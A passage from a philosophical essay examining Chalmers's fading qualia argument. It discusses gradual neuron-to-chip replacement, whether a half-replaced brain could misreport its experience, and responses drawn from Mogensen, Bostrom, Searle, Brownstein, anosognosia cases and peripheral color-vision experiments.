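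Mogensen replies that H still passes through every value on its way down. The abrupt change is in whether a given value is stable, and he argues that stability is not a magnitude. Chalmers's claim was about how one magnitude depends on another, so Mogensen thinks the abrupt change doesn't refute it. He also says that without further assumptions we can't tell whether H falls quickly or slowly.

The equation supports his claim about speed. Take Chalmers's round figure of 10¹¹ neurons and suppose that L falls by 1 in total as the surgeon replaces them all. The critical replacement then takes L below −0.25 by at most 10⁻¹¹. Because this change is so small, vividness stays near 0.71 for at least half a million units of time, then falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in about 15 units. The equation doesn't specify the unit. If it is a millisecond, Dave's experience lasts for more than eight minutes after the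 operation and then collapses faster than he could form a thought about it. If it is a day, he spends two weeks with badly faded experience while still telling everyone that the colors are bright.

On the first reading, the model avoids most of what Chalmers finds implausible about Joe. A system that passes through faded experience in 15 milliseconds is hardly out of touch with its experience the way Joe is. Mogensen is right that the intermediate values occur, but Chalmers needs a system that stays at one of them long enough to be wrong about its experience.

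### What L would have to count

Mogensen also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this, and say only that we should not assume otherwise. That may be enough to show that Chalmers has left a possibility open, but it is no reason to believe that experience would vanish at a single step. The equation is also harder to believe once we ask what L measures in Dave's case.

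L is negative at the cliff, so it can't be a plain count, but it could be a count measured from some baseline. If L counts active components, whatever their material, it never changes, because each chip is as active as the neuron it replaced. H then doesn't change either, so Robot's experience is as vivid as Dave's, as Chalmers concludes.

For experience to vanish, L has to count living neurons and leave out the chips. A defender of absent qualia may assume this, because Chalmers's argument starts by granting that the material matters. But the model then differs from the systems that make it attractive. A real neural network's activity changes at a bifurcation because its components begin to affect one another differently. The components in Dave's series affect one another exactly as before, so his brain's activity goes through no bifurcation. The sudden loss of experience would have to come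 from a separate law that connects the amount of neural material to experience.

Under a law of that form, H = 0 is a stable state for any L below zero. If the surgeon lets Dave's experience die away and then puts the critical neuron back, L returns to just above −0.25 but his experience doesn't return. It stays at zero until L rises past zero, which on the figures above means restoring a quarter of his neurons. The surgeon therefore can't switch Dave's experience on and off by swapping one neuron. But if a surgeon made two physically identical systems at L = −0.10, one by replacing Dave's neurons and the other by putting neurons into Robot, the first would have a vividness of 0.94 and the second would have none.

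Someone who thinks that experience *is* a kind of brain activity can't accept this. A dualist could accept it by treating vividness as a quantity with its own history, but would have to give up the idea that a brain's present physical state determines what it now experiences. The remaining option is to say that the two systems differ in some physical respect that doesn't affect how their parts interact, but then that respect, more than the number of neurons, would explain the difference in experience.

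Mogensen considers whether consciousness might require some other variable to be at a stable equilibrium. That variable can't be vividness, because any vividness above zero already means there is experience, and he doesn't see what else it could be. Herzog and colleagues offer a candidate in *Time Slices*, where they propose that processing becomes conscious only when it settles into an attractor, a stable state toward which nearby states move. But this doesn't explain how replacement could make experience vanish. Which attractors a network has depends on how its components affect one another, so Robot's processing would settle whenever Dave's did.

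Mogensen defends a sudden loss differently. On his account, the content of experience stays the same until the physical state that carries it ends, perhaps at a sharp boundary that nobody could locate. In the Sebastián and Martínez model, experience becomes less vivid before the sudden loss. If Dave starts at L = 0, with a vividness of 1, the last systems before the cliff have a vividness of about 0.71, yet they describe the uniforms in exactly the words Dave uses.

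## The half-replaced brain that reports vivid colors

Joe is the system halfway between Dave and Robot, and he is at the same basketball game. He shouts about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but if experience fades along the series, he sees something like tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the roar of the crowd but hears a distant rumble, and he says his head is throbbing but feels a slight twinge. When asked about the clothes in the stands, he describes many shades of red, some of which look exactly alike to him. Joe isn't lying, and he shows no sign of confusion.

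Chalmers doesn't claim to know what faded experience would be like. Besides pink and brown, he suggests very faint red and yellow, or colors darkened almost to black, and adds that there are probably ways of fading that we can't conceive. However experience fades, brightness and fine distinctions must both diminish before it ends, or the last step would be another sudden disappearance. So anyone who holds that experience fades has to accept that, for part of the series, it is both duller and coarser than the systems describe it.

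As an invented example, suppose the series is divided into 100 steps, from Dave at stage 0 to Robot at stage 100, and vividness is rated from 0 to 10. Every system reports a vividness of 10, because every system talks as Dave does. Suppose experienced vividness falls evenly, to 10 − k/10 at stage k, so the report is too high by k/10. Suppose also that Dave can tell 20 shades of red apart, and that the number of shades that look different falls at the same rate. Nobody has measured any of this, and a real decline need not be even.

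| Stage | Vividness reported | Vividness experienced | Error | Shades of red reported | Shades experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Dave) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 (Joe) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 75 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 95 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 (Robot) | 10 | none | no subject to be mistaken | 20 | none |

The error grows along the series, but by the last stage no one is left to be mistaken. Chalmers grants that a system without experience might make wildly false claims, since in a sense "there is nobody in there to be wrong". Schwitzgebel, in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), says Robot can be described either as introspecting and getting the wrong answer, or as not introspecting at all, because introspection must be about an experience. Either way, people who believe in absent qualia already accept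 that Robot's reports are false, so those reports give them no reason to change their minds.

Chalmers therefore needs a system in the middle that has enough experience to count as a subject and is badly wrong about it. At stage 5 the report is too high by only half a point, and ordinary people may well misjudge their experience by that much. At stage 99 the experience is so faint that one might wonder whether it belongs to anybody. Joe is far enough from both ends to avoid these doubts.

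### The premise about accuracy

Joe is supposed to violate the premise that *a conscious, rational being with no functional impairment is generally right about its own experience*. The word "rational" and the clause about impairment exclude people whose ways of forming beliefs have broken down. Chalmers also sets aside distraction and requires that the being have the concepts to make judgments about its experience, so an infant that makes no such judgments is not a counterexample. "Generally" allows for slips, such as calling a shade crimson when it looked maroon. Chalmers also says that such beings are *capable* of accurate judgments, so someone who answers carelessly but would do better on a second look is not an exception.

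Chalmers presents the premise as an empirical generalization from the cases we know. He sometimes puts it more strongly, saying that no rational system with unimpaired mechanisms can be as mistaken as Joe. Vacchablogga's *fading qualia*, an unsigned blog post, takes this strong version as the key premise. The argument needs only the weaker claim that errors as large as Joe's are very unlikely, because it concludes only that Robot is probably conscious.

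The clause about impairment is harder to interpret. If impairment means a departure from Dave's functional organization, Joe isn't impaired, because he shares that organization completely. Mogensen reports that Block thinks Joe *is* impaired on a natural reading, because the processes he uses to examine his experience are misfiring, and that Block thinks defining impairment by organization alone begs the question. Mogensen has some sympathy with this. He thinks the premise needs a clearer statement and a firmer basis, but he also says that something intuitively bizarre is going on in Joe's case, and he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the premise.

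Chalmers has kept the premise in later versions of the argument. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 essay on the singularity, he considers people who move their brains into a computer bit by bit. He rejects gradual fading because it would require a conscious system "deeply out of touch with its own conscious experience". His *Reality+* (2022) defends the thesis that virtual minds are genuine minds, according to his *Précis of Reality+*. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022), Chalmers again considers replacing neurons one at a time in the book and finds it implausible that we could be massively out of touch with our experience.

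*Reality+* also keeps the requirement of exactness. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) criticizes a passage in which Chalmers supposes a perfect simulation of every neuron and any other process that affects how the brain functions.

In the singularity essay, Chalmers also imagines a society where many people have had parts of their brains replaced. If experience fades, these people have badly degraded consciousness while "swearing that nothing has changed". He expects that hardly anyone would believe this of friends and relatives who were behaving normally, and he is probably right. But the friends and relatives would behave the same way whether or not their experience had faded, so their behavior would not be new evidence.

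In 1996, Chalmers thought that his companion argument about the switch made a stronger case against absent qualia. By 2010, as Mogensen notes, he considered the fading qualia argument the stronger of the two.

### Words, judgments and second looks

"Joe is wrong about his experience" could mean that his words are false, that his judgments are false, or that he cannot correct them. These claims need different support.

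Joe's organization makes his mouth move as Dave's would, so he says "bright red". False words alone aren't very puzzling, since a loudspeaker playing a recording of Dave's voice would produce the same sentence. The sentence may also be true. Chalmers uses "red experience" as shorthand for the kind of color experience he usually has when he looks at red things. Suppose Joe has been half silicon all his life and uses "bright red" to mean the kind of experience he usually gets from red things in good light. Then his tepid pink fits the description, and he has told the truth. If every color were half as vivid for him as for Dave, he would also be right that tomatoes look duller at dusk than at noon.

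This defense is weaker if Joe was Dave until last week and learned his color words as Dave, and it doesn't work for distinctions. If Joe says two reds look different to him when they look the same, he is wrong whatever he means by "red." Chalmers relies on a similar contrast when he explains why inverted qualia involve no systematic error. People who see blue where others see red can still experience every distinction they report, as intensely as they say, while Joe goes on describing structure that his experience has lost.

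Chalmers calls Joe's *judgments* false only "on a functional construal of judgment". On this account, to judge that the uniforms look bright is to be in a state with the causes and effects that such a judgment normally has. Joe is in that state because Dave is. Someone who rejects the account could say, as Searle did of his patient, that Joe's voice still reports red although Joe knows the report is false.

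Vacchablogga mentions another complication, from Chalmers's own views. Chalmers thinks a judgment about one's present experience can consist partly of the experience itself. If so, Joe's judgment about his pink can't be quite the same as Dave's judgment about his red, and we can't assume that isomorphs share all their judgments without first assuming that they share their experiences. The post suggests using a more modest premise instead, that a system's organization determines whether it judges its experience to have *changed*. Dave makes no such judgment during the game, so Joe doesn't either. If Joe used to be Dave, his experience has gone from bright red to tepid pink without his thinking that anything happened, which is strange enough for Chalmers's argument.

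Joe also cannot correct himself. Suppose a friend tells him about the chips and asks him to hold a red jersey next to a pink towel and think carefully about how each one looks. Joe will do what Dave would have done after hearing the same news, which is to look carefully and say that the jersey is obviously bright red. More effort doesn't help, because Joe always puts in the same effort as Dave would and reaches the same verdict. This inability conflicts most directly with the premise, because Joe would only be careless if he misjudged his colors at a glance but got them right on reflection.

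### What Joe has half of

Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, but Chalmers points out that the person's abilities fade with it. A drowsy spectator loses track of the score and doesn't insist on being wide awake. A dog's color experience is less rich than ours, and the dog can't tell as many colors apart. Joe's eyes and brain, however, still discriminate between slightly different wavelengths as well as Dave's do. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes how a person's awareness on the way to unconsciousness may break into fragments that become briefer, scarcer and more diffuse, so that several things change at once. Sleepers and dogs are therefore a poor guide to what would be halved if Joe were half-conscious.

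Joe's report is false on some readings of "half conscious" and true on others. If an opponent of the argument can adopt a reading on which the report is true, Joe's experience can fade without violating the accuracy premise.

In Chalmers's original description, the qualities of Joe's experience get duller. Setting aside doubts about what Joe means by his words, his report of bright red is then false, because he experiences tepid pink. Schwitzgebel objects that we naturally think of pink as a different experience from red, not a lesser one. A person looking at a pink shirt is no less conscious than a person looking at a red one. If the pink keeps getting paler, it ends in white, and seeing white is an experience too. The crowd noise raises the same problem, since someone who hears a distant rumble in a quiet room may be hearing it perfectly clearly.

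Schwitzgebel doesn't press this objection, because he thinks borderline consciousness is difficult or impossible for anyone to imagine. Chalmers could add that pink was only an example. Still, much of the argument's appeal is that a person who sees pink and says "bright red" is plainly wrong. If the example doesn't show what it is like to be nearly unconscious, we need some other reason to think that a nearly unconscious person would be wrong.

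In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers partly avoids the problem by describing faded consciousness in the middle of the series as less *complex* than the original. One of his examples is an experience of color that shrinks from three dimensions to black and white. Colors ordinarily vary in hue, saturation and lightness, and in black and white only lightness is left. Suppose a team in red is playing a team in green, and the two uniforms are equally light. Joe sees the same gray on both teams, yet he says the uniforms look completely different, and he never mixes up the players. His report is false whatever he means by "red". A loss of dimensions also looks more like a loss of experience than a change from red to pink does. But it doesn't end in a total absence of experience, since someone who sees only a uniform gray field still has a very simple experience and may be wide awake.

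His other example is the loss of a whole element of consciousness, such as hearing, while vision stays. In this case Joe is completely right about the uniforms but completely wrong about the noise, which he complains about although he hears nothing. If this could happen, it would be the clearest violation of the accuracy premise. But the example doesn't settle what fading is like, because Joe's hearing must itself have either faded or stopped suddenly. It also assumes that one sense can disappear while the others continue as before, which Mogensen denies for replacements that keep the brain's overall pattern of activity.

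### Less of the same experience

Bostrom proposes that a system like Joe could have less experience than Dave, but of exactly the same quality. He argues that two brains in identical states would have two experiences, not one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so there would be no moral objection to it. So the amount of experience can vary while its quality stays the same.

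Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience need not be a whole number. He assumes that a computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines building it out of unreliable parts. A part that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1 might work correctly 99 percent of the time. A run of 1,000 such operations would go perfectly about once in 23,000 attempts, and a program that produced experience would surely need far more operations. Suppose a long run goes perfectly anyway. If the parts had been fully reliable, the computer would have been running the program and would have had the experience. If they had been responding at random, the correct sequence would have been a coincidence, with no program running and no experience.

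Bostrom argues that in the cases between these extremes, we can't say that some pieces of the experience are present and others missing, because all the pieces depend on the parts in the same way. He also finds it implausible that the whole experience would disappear at some exact level of reliability. He proposes that the run can produce a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85 of one, without the experience being dull or muffled.

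If Joe's experience dwindles like this, he is right when he says he sees bright red. He doesn't overlook a change in quality, because there isn't one. Bostrom admits that the idea is puzzling and asks what could change when a pain goes from 1 unit to 0.3 but feels just the same. He answers that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person suffers instead of two.

Mogensen objects that this doesn't tell us what happens at the end of the series. If reducing the quantity of an experience always preserves its quality, Robot is conscious. If the quality survives until the final step and then vanishes, vivid experience has disappeared suddenly. Bostrom seems to have a reply. A piano note keeps roughly the same pitch as it dies away, and nobody finds it mysterious that the pitch doesn't slide to zero before the sound ends. On the invented scale, the system at stage 99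 would have a hundredth of an experience with a vividness of 10. Losing that hundredth is a small change in quantity, and the last change would be far smaller if the surgeon replaced the neurons one by one, so Chalmers's complaint about a brute discontinuity would not apply.

A bigger difficulty is that the quantity of experience falls in Bostrom's cases because the parts become less reliable, whereas Joe's chips are exactly as reliable as the neurons they replaced. Nothing in those cases suggests that Joe has less experience than Dave. A defender of the biological theory would have to add a law tying the quantity of experience to the amount of living tissue. Bostrom says only that fading of this kind would undercut Chalmers's argument, and that the principle of organizational invariance might be plausible on other grounds.

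The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* raises the related question of whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. If they could, Joe's headache might throb as hard as Dave's but be less conscious, and Joe's complaint about it would be true. The agenda leaves open both this question and whether consciousness comes in degrees at all.

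Mogensen describes a different way an experience could degrade while the colors in it stay bright. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing less hard each time. The handwriting gets fainter, but the socks it describes are as bright in the last legible line as in the first. Joe's experience might likewise be faint and still present the uniforms as bright red. He would be wrong only if he also claimed that the experience itself was in good condition, which spectators at basketball games don't usually do.

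Another possibility, and Mogensen's main proposal, is that there is no fact about whether Joe is conscious. On this view, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and it is determinately true that he has no other experience. Joe therefore doesn't see tepid pink or hear a distant rumble. The accuracy premise is about conscious beings, and we could not truly say of any system in the series that it was conscious and wrong about what it was experiencing.

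## Whether the half-replaced brain could know its colors had faded

If Joe knew his colors had faded but couldn't say so, he would not be mistaken about them. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle describes a patient in roughly this position, who is going blind because his brain is deteriorating. His doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex and add more as the damage spreads. In one version, his conscious experience shrinks while his behavior stays the same. When the doctors hold up something red and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, out of his control, say that he sees a red object.

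If Joe is like this patient, his words are false but his beliefs about his experience are true. An opponent of Chalmers could then accept that experience fades and still hold that rational, conscious beings are generally right about what they experience.

Real people can know things they can't express. Searle mentions patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can leave someone completely paralyzed but fully conscious. Such a patient's brain supports the thought "I can hear you", but the damaged nerves don't carry commands to the muscles. Joe's nerves and muscles work perfectly, and his brain does just what Dave's does, so it is hard to see what in his head could support the thought "I am going blind".

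### No room for a new belief

Chalmers argues that nothing could:

1. A belief has to make a difference somewhere in the way a system works, if not to its behavior then at least to some internal process.
2. Joe's remaining neurons do exactly what they did in Dave, where they helped to support thoughts such as "Nice basketball game".
3. The chips do what the missing neurons did. Searle, who doubts that silicon can support a mind, can hardly say that the chips hold the new belief.
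4. Neurons and chips might somehow produce the belief together, but the organization is the same throughout, so this joint effect would leave no trace in the processing.
5. Joe therefore has no belief that he is going blind, no desire to cry out and no amazement at his own voice.

The argument depends heavily on step 1. Half of Joe's brain is silicon, so he differs physically from Dave, and one could hold that the same activity supports one belief in neurons and another in a mixture of neurons and chips. Chalmers replies that such a rule would be arbitrary and capricious. It would assign "pretty colors!" to an organization in neurons and "Alas!" to the same organization in silicon.

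The rule looks even stranger when applied to a train of thought. Suppose the trapped Joe thinks that he can't see, then that he must warn the doctors, then that he might be able to signal by blinking. Each thought leads sensibly to the next, but his brain is going through the same steps that underlie Dave's admiring the uniforms, approving of a pass and wanting a drink. Some law would have to turn Dave's train of thought into Joe's and keep it rational, even though no process in the brain corresponded to the reasoning. A biological theory might explain why silicon has no thoughts, but it gives no reason to expect a mixture of neurons and silicon to have sensible new ones.

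Searle's own story is easier to believe because it requires less of the chips. In it, they duplicate the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system while the regions responsible for consciousness deteriorate. Suppose the chips control the patient's voice by themselves, and what remains of his cortex no longer receives signals from his eyes. That cortex could support the thought "I can't see" in the ordinary way. But it would be doing something it didn't do before, so the principle of organizational invariance wouldn't apply to this patient, just as it doesn't apply to the one who becomes paralyzed.

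Searle offered the story as a conceptual possibility, to show that consciousness and behavior can exist without each other. He thought it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. Chalmers's claim is about what the laws of nature allow, so it is compatible with Searle's point. The trapped patient is a problem for Chalmers only if someone claims that Joe would actually end up like him.

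### A mind that thinks for itself

Chalmers makes an exception to step 1 for "a dualist of a very strong variety". Many property dualists think experiences are nonphysical but beliefs consist in the brain's processing. A stronger dualist thinks beliefs, too, go beyond that processing. Yetter-Chappell (2016), in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment*, recommends a view of this kind, arguing that anyone who takes experiences to be nonphysical should think of persons and their thoughts as partly made of experience. The drawback is that a complete account of the brain's processing would leave out part of what it is to believe or notice something.

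Her view doesn't obviously allow Joe to know what has happened to him. She suggests that the experiential side of thought runs parallel to the processes in the brain. Joe's brain is going through the same process that accompanies Dave's enjoyment of the colors, so one would expect Joe to experience a faded enjoyment of them, not alarm at losing them. For Joe to be alarmed, as Searle's patient is, a dualist would have to hold that thoughts can diverge from the brain's processes.

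Nonphysical thoughts either affect the brain or they don't. If Dave's nonphysical thoughts help to move his mouth, Joe's alarm should affect his mouth too, and he should start to talk about going blind. A chip that didn't respond to the alarm would not be a proper copy of a neuron that would have. The alternative is *epiphenomenalism*, on which physical processes produce nonphysical states but those states have no physical effects. In that case Dave's thoughts never controlled his voice either, so Joe has not lost control of anything. His thoughts and words just no longer agree. A strong dualist can believe this, but then has to explain why they agreed so well before the surgery.

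### Judgments with and without experience in them

Anyone who rejects these free-floating thoughts should say that Joe makes the same judgments as Dave, at least in the functional sense. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers describes a judgment in this sense as what is left of a belief after we subtract any experience that is part of it. A person and their zombie twin share all such judgments.

Chalmers distinguishes judgments about the world ("That's red!"), judgments about one's own experience ("I'm having a red sensation now") and judgments about experience in general ("Sensations are mysterious"). Joe is wrong only about what he is experiencing. He is right that the uniforms are red, and he is as right as Dave about whether sensations are mysterious.

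On the functional account, Joe can't know that his colors have faded, because knowing it requires believing it and he is disposed to deny it. Chalmers holds, however, that having an experience puts a person in direct contact with it, a relation he calls *acquaintance*, and that this contact is the main evidence for beliefs about the experience. Joe is therefore acquainted with tepid pink for the whole game and has the evidence he needs, but his judgment doesn't respond to it.

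On a different account, the experience is part of the belief. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, develops this account with a variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson's Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about color vision but has only ever seen black and white. When she first sees a tomato, she learns that seeing red is like *this*. Chalmers adds Inverted Mary, who is physically identical to Mary but gets from red things the experience that Mary will get from green things. Inverted Mary also learns that seeing red is like *this*, but what she learns is different, even though their brains are in the same state. Chalmers explains the difference by comparing the new concept to an open slot that the experience itself fills.

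Suppose Mary attends to the color she is experiencing and thinks "this quality is R", where R is a concept formed in the same act of attention, with that quality as its content. Chalmers calls this a *direct* belief. It cannot be false, because "this quality" and "R" refer to the same quality.

Joe can have direct beliefs too. V is Dave's vivid red and P is Joe's tepid pink. When Dave attends to the uniforms and thinks "it looks like *this*", he believes that the quality is V, and when Joe does the same, he believes that it is P. Their thoughts differ although their brains work in the same way. Both thoughts are true, but Joe's other thoughts are less secure.

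| Thought | Dave's | Joe's |
|---|---|---|
| "It looks like *this*" | true | true |
| "This is vivid red" | true | false, unless his concept of vivid red has changed |
| "These two reds look different" | true | false, if they look the same to him |
| "The crowd sounds like *this*" | true | false or empty, if he no longer hears anything |

When Joe thinks "This is vivid red," he applies a concept he already had. Chalmers says that such beliefs can be false, and discusses someone who expects a burn and momentarily mistakes a cold sensation for a hot one. He thinks this person's direct belief, if there is one, is a true belief about coldness, and that the mistake is to classify the sensation as hot. On this account, Joe makes the same kind of mistake about everything he sees and never corrects it.

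The defense that Joe means something different by "vivid red" is somewhat stronger here, even if he learned his color words as Dave. Chalmers suggests that when we think about a color we are not seeing, what we have in mind depends on something like a faint image of it and on our dispositions to have such images and to recognize the color. If Joe's images are now pink and he picks out pink experiences as "vivid red", his concept may have faded along with his experience.

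Joe is still mistaken about distinctions. If two jerseys look the same to him, his direct beliefs "this is P" and "that is P" are both true, but he wrongly judges that the jerseys look different. Chalmers allows for this kind of error. He considers someone who attends to two different color qualities and takes them to be the same, and says this person has two true direct beliefs and a false belief about how they are related.

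The case of the crowd noise follows from what Chalmers says about Mary's zombie twin. She has no experience to give her concept content, so the concept is probably empty and her belief is either false or not about anything. If Joe had lost his hearing completely, he would be in her position whenever he complained about the noise.

On this account Joe has a true belief about his faded color, but the thought that the uniforms look like *this* doesn't tell him that they look dull. To know that, he would have to judge the color faint or compare it with how the uniforms used to look, and any such judgment would require a change in his processing. Most of Chalmers's reply to Searle therefore stands. Chalmers's later view lets the content of a belief vary without any change in how the brain works, which in 1995 he had seemed to allow only to strong dualists. But only the quality the belief refers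 to varies, so Joe still can't be amazed or plan to warn the doctors.

If believing is partly a matter of experience, as Yetter-Chappell's broader view holds, then Joe's beliefs should fade along with his colors. A system near the end of the series would hardly believe anything, in her sense, and so would hardly be mistaken. This makes the late cases somewhat less odd, but it helps less with Joe, who still has a good deal of experience left.

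### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Joe's judgments about color are the same whether his experience is vivid or faded. Chalmers thinks something similar holds for everyone. He imagines his zombie twin hunched over a computer, writing chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness and professing a love of deep greens and purples. The processes in the twin's brain explain every word. The same processes occur in Chalmers's brain, so they explain his words too, and the explanation never has to mention his experience. He calls this the *paradox of phenomenal judgment* and traces it to four claims:

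1. Physical events have complete physical explanations.
2. The physical facts logically determine what a person judges about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically determine whether the person is conscious.
4. We know that we are conscious.

If the first two claims are true, our judgments about consciousness have a purely physical explanation. If the third is also true, that explanation doesn't imply that we are conscious. It is then hard to see how those judgments could amount to the knowledge described in the fourth claim.

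Some dualists reject the first of the four claims because they think experience acts on the brain. Others reject the second and say that a zombie doesn't really judge anything, but Chalmers points out that it would still be surprising if experience were irrelevant to the sounds we make and the words we type. Reductionists reject the third claim, and those who deny that consciousness exists reject the fourth. Chalmers thinks all four are probably true. He answers that the experience itself, which the twin doesn't have, justifies his belief that he is conscious. He replies "So what?" to the objection that he would have formed the belief even without the experience.

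Joe's case is awkward for anyone who accepts all this. If Dave's experience plays no part in explaining why he judges his colors to be vivid, we should expect him to keep making that judgment as Joe, when his colors have faded but his processing is the same. That processing fully explains Joe's error, so an opponent can fairly ask Chalmers why the error should surprise us.

Chalmers can say that the surprise concerns the laws of nature. When he looks for the laws connecting experience with physical processes, he assumes that people's reports about their experiences are broadly accurate. He admits that he can't prove this, and treats it partly as a constraint on any theory of consciousness. If the laws tie experience to organization alone, judgment and experience can match in every system, because the organization fixes both. If the laws also require neurons, Dave's judgments match his experience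 but Joe's don't.

This gives Chalmers a reason to find Joe's error surprising, but a weaker one than his description of Joe suggests. Everyone whose reports we have relied on had a brain made of neurons, so both kinds of law fit the evidence equally well. The case against Joe's error then depends on assuming that the simpler law, which makes no exception for silicon, is more likely to be true.

Opponents who think that experience does affect judgment can explain Joe's error in another way. They can say that vividness is a feature of living neurons and normally helps cause the judgment "this is vivid". Joe's chips now produce that judgment without the vividness, just as a recording of a doorbell can convince someone that a visitor is at the door. On this view, people are usually right about their experience because it causes their judgments about it, and Joe is wrong because the surgeon has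 replaced that cause.

### Would a match need fine-tuning?

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, argues that experience must have physical effects, because otherwise it would be an extraordinary coincidence that what we say about it is true. He imagines an island whose inhabitants have all been zombies from birth. They develop language and philosophy without contact with conscious people. If experience has no physical effects, they should eventually describe colors and sensations, and say that their experience is continuous and has a single center. Brownstein thinks this is extremely unlikely, since nobody on the island has ever had an experience to describe.

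Brownstein argues that the equations of physics contain no information about experience. If experience has no effects, that information would have to lie in the exact starting positions of the particles, set up so that people would later say true things about what they felt. Physicists call this sort of dependence on exact starting conditions *fine-tuning*, and he considers it highly undesirable in a theory. He thinks the usual zombie example hides the fine-tuning. Philosophers take the physical history of a conscious person and subtract the experience, but in his view the experience has already influenced that history. He thinks zombies who had to start from nothing would never come to talk as we do.

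Chalmers gives a reason to expect that the islanders would talk about experience. He imagines designing a machine that perceives things and reflects on what it perceives. Giving the machine access to the state of each of its sensors would be inefficient, so when asked how it knows that a tricycle is red, it would probably say that the tricycle just looks red. It might then wonder why red looks the way it does. If that is right, the islanders would talk about experience because of how their brains work, without needing any special arrangement of particles.

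This explains why people make claims about experience, but not why the claims are true. Brownstein is right that their truth also needs an explanation. A law connecting brain processes with experience could explain it without fine-tuning the starting positions, although one could still ask why the law happens to make our claims true. Someone who believes both that experience has no effects and that it fades in Joe needs a stranger law, one that makes reports of experience true in whole brains and increasingly false as chips replace the neurons.

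Brownstein concludes that experience does affect the brain, by influencing which of several possible quantum outcomes occurs. This would mean changing the Born rule, the standard rule for calculating the probabilities of those outcomes. In his own replacement case, a chip takes over the part of the brain responsible for color perception. The patient can still pick out the green object, but only by a kind of hunch. Brownstein infers that the patient would behave differently, and that experience must therefore make a difference. But if the chip preserved the organization of the brain, the patient would say that the object looked green, just as before. The example assumes that experience affects behavior, so it can't prove this.

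If Brownstein's conclusion is nevertheless correct, what Joe reports depends on how the surgeon designs the chips. If they left out the influence of experience, the neighboring neurons would behave differently, and Joe might well say that the colors were fading. He would keep talking about bright red if the chips imitated that influence, because his judgments would be responding to a substitute for the experience that normally guides them.

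## Whether its reports about its experience can be trusted

The same process in Joe's brain makes him say that the uniforms look bright red, whether his colors are vivid or faded. Chalmers treats the accuracy premise as a generalization from familiar cases, so he thinks we should still believe Joe. Nearly all of those cases involve people, who sometimes make large mistakes about what they see and feel. An opponent can look among those mistakes for one like the mistake Joe would be making if his colors had faded.

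### Patients who deny what they have lost

When a person falls asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, so this is not such a case. Chalmers says the same about an evolutionary series from people back to trilobites, sea animals that died out some 250 million years ago. Trilobites presumably experienced less than we do, but they could also do less. He notes one apparent exception, in which a sleeping person may believe they are wide awake in a noisy crowd, but that person is probably dreaming, and then the intense experience is real.

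People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. The usual cause is one or more strokes that destroy the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, though the eyes themselves may be healthy. If a doctor holds up some fingers, the patient may confidently give the wrong number. Patients describe clothes that nobody is wearing, and when they walk into furniture, they blame poor light or say they have mislaid their glasses. Neurologists call this *confabulation*, which means inventing details to fill a gap while sincerely believing them.

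Chalmers accepts that people who deny their blindness probably have no visual experience but believe that they do. He answers that their ways of forming beliefs are damaged, and that someone in that state might believe anything. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws ordinary inferences and doesn't confabulate. The patients are also wrong about the room around them, as an eye test would quickly show. Joe would pass any eye test, because he is wrong only about his experience. If he says that a fan in the tenth row is wearing a crimson scarf, the scarf is crimson.

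Some of the patients may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. They would then be right that they are having a visual experience and wrong only about where it comes from.

Chalmers seems to overstate how far the damage spreads, though. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) notes that patients with *anosognosia*, the denial of a deficit, may deny one deficit while complaining about others. His main example is people paralyzed on one side of the body. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise the paralyzed arm, the arm stays still, but the patient says it is moving. Block cites Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argue that hallucination is probably not the explanation. If they are right, the patient may experience the arm as still while sincerely claiming that it moves.

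Block admits that the evidence is incomplete. He has watched quite a few videos of these patients, and nobody in them asks whether the patient has the *experience* of moving the arm, which is different from claiming to move it. He also grants that the patients have a pathology of the sort Chalmers excludes, because they don't know that one leg is paralyzed and fall when they try to walk. But the patients do show that a conscious person who can hold a conversation can make a huge, sincere mistake that is confined to one topic.

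### Color at the edge of vision

Healthy people make mistakes about color too. Most of us would say we see color right out to the edges of a scene. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson tested this with virtual reality headsets that tracked where the wearer was looking. According to Gizmodo, 160 people explored scenes with sound and were given no task. For the first seven seconds everything was in color. The headset then removed the color from everything except an area around the point where the person was looking, and this area moved with their eyes.

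Most people never noticed that everything outside the colored area was black and white. The size of that area varied, and even when it covered less than 5 percent of the display, almost a third of the participants failed to notice. In a second experiment, people deliberately attended to the edges of their vision but still missed the loss of color over a large part of the scene.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on headsets. In a separate experiment by Cohen and Jordan Rubenstein, which the blogger Neuroskeptic describes, people with normal vision looked at the center of a series of pictures and watched for a certain feature. Many didn't notice major color distortions toward the edges.

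How closely this case resembles Joe's depends on what happened to people's experience when the color disappeared. Perhaps their experience lost its color at the edges and they didn't notice, which would be very like Joe. Perhaps their brains filled in the missing color, in which case they were right about their experience even though they were wrong about the display. Or perhaps the edges had never looked colored to them. Then nothing in their experience changed after seven seconds, and their mistake was a belief they already held, that they saw color there. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it recorded only what people noticed.

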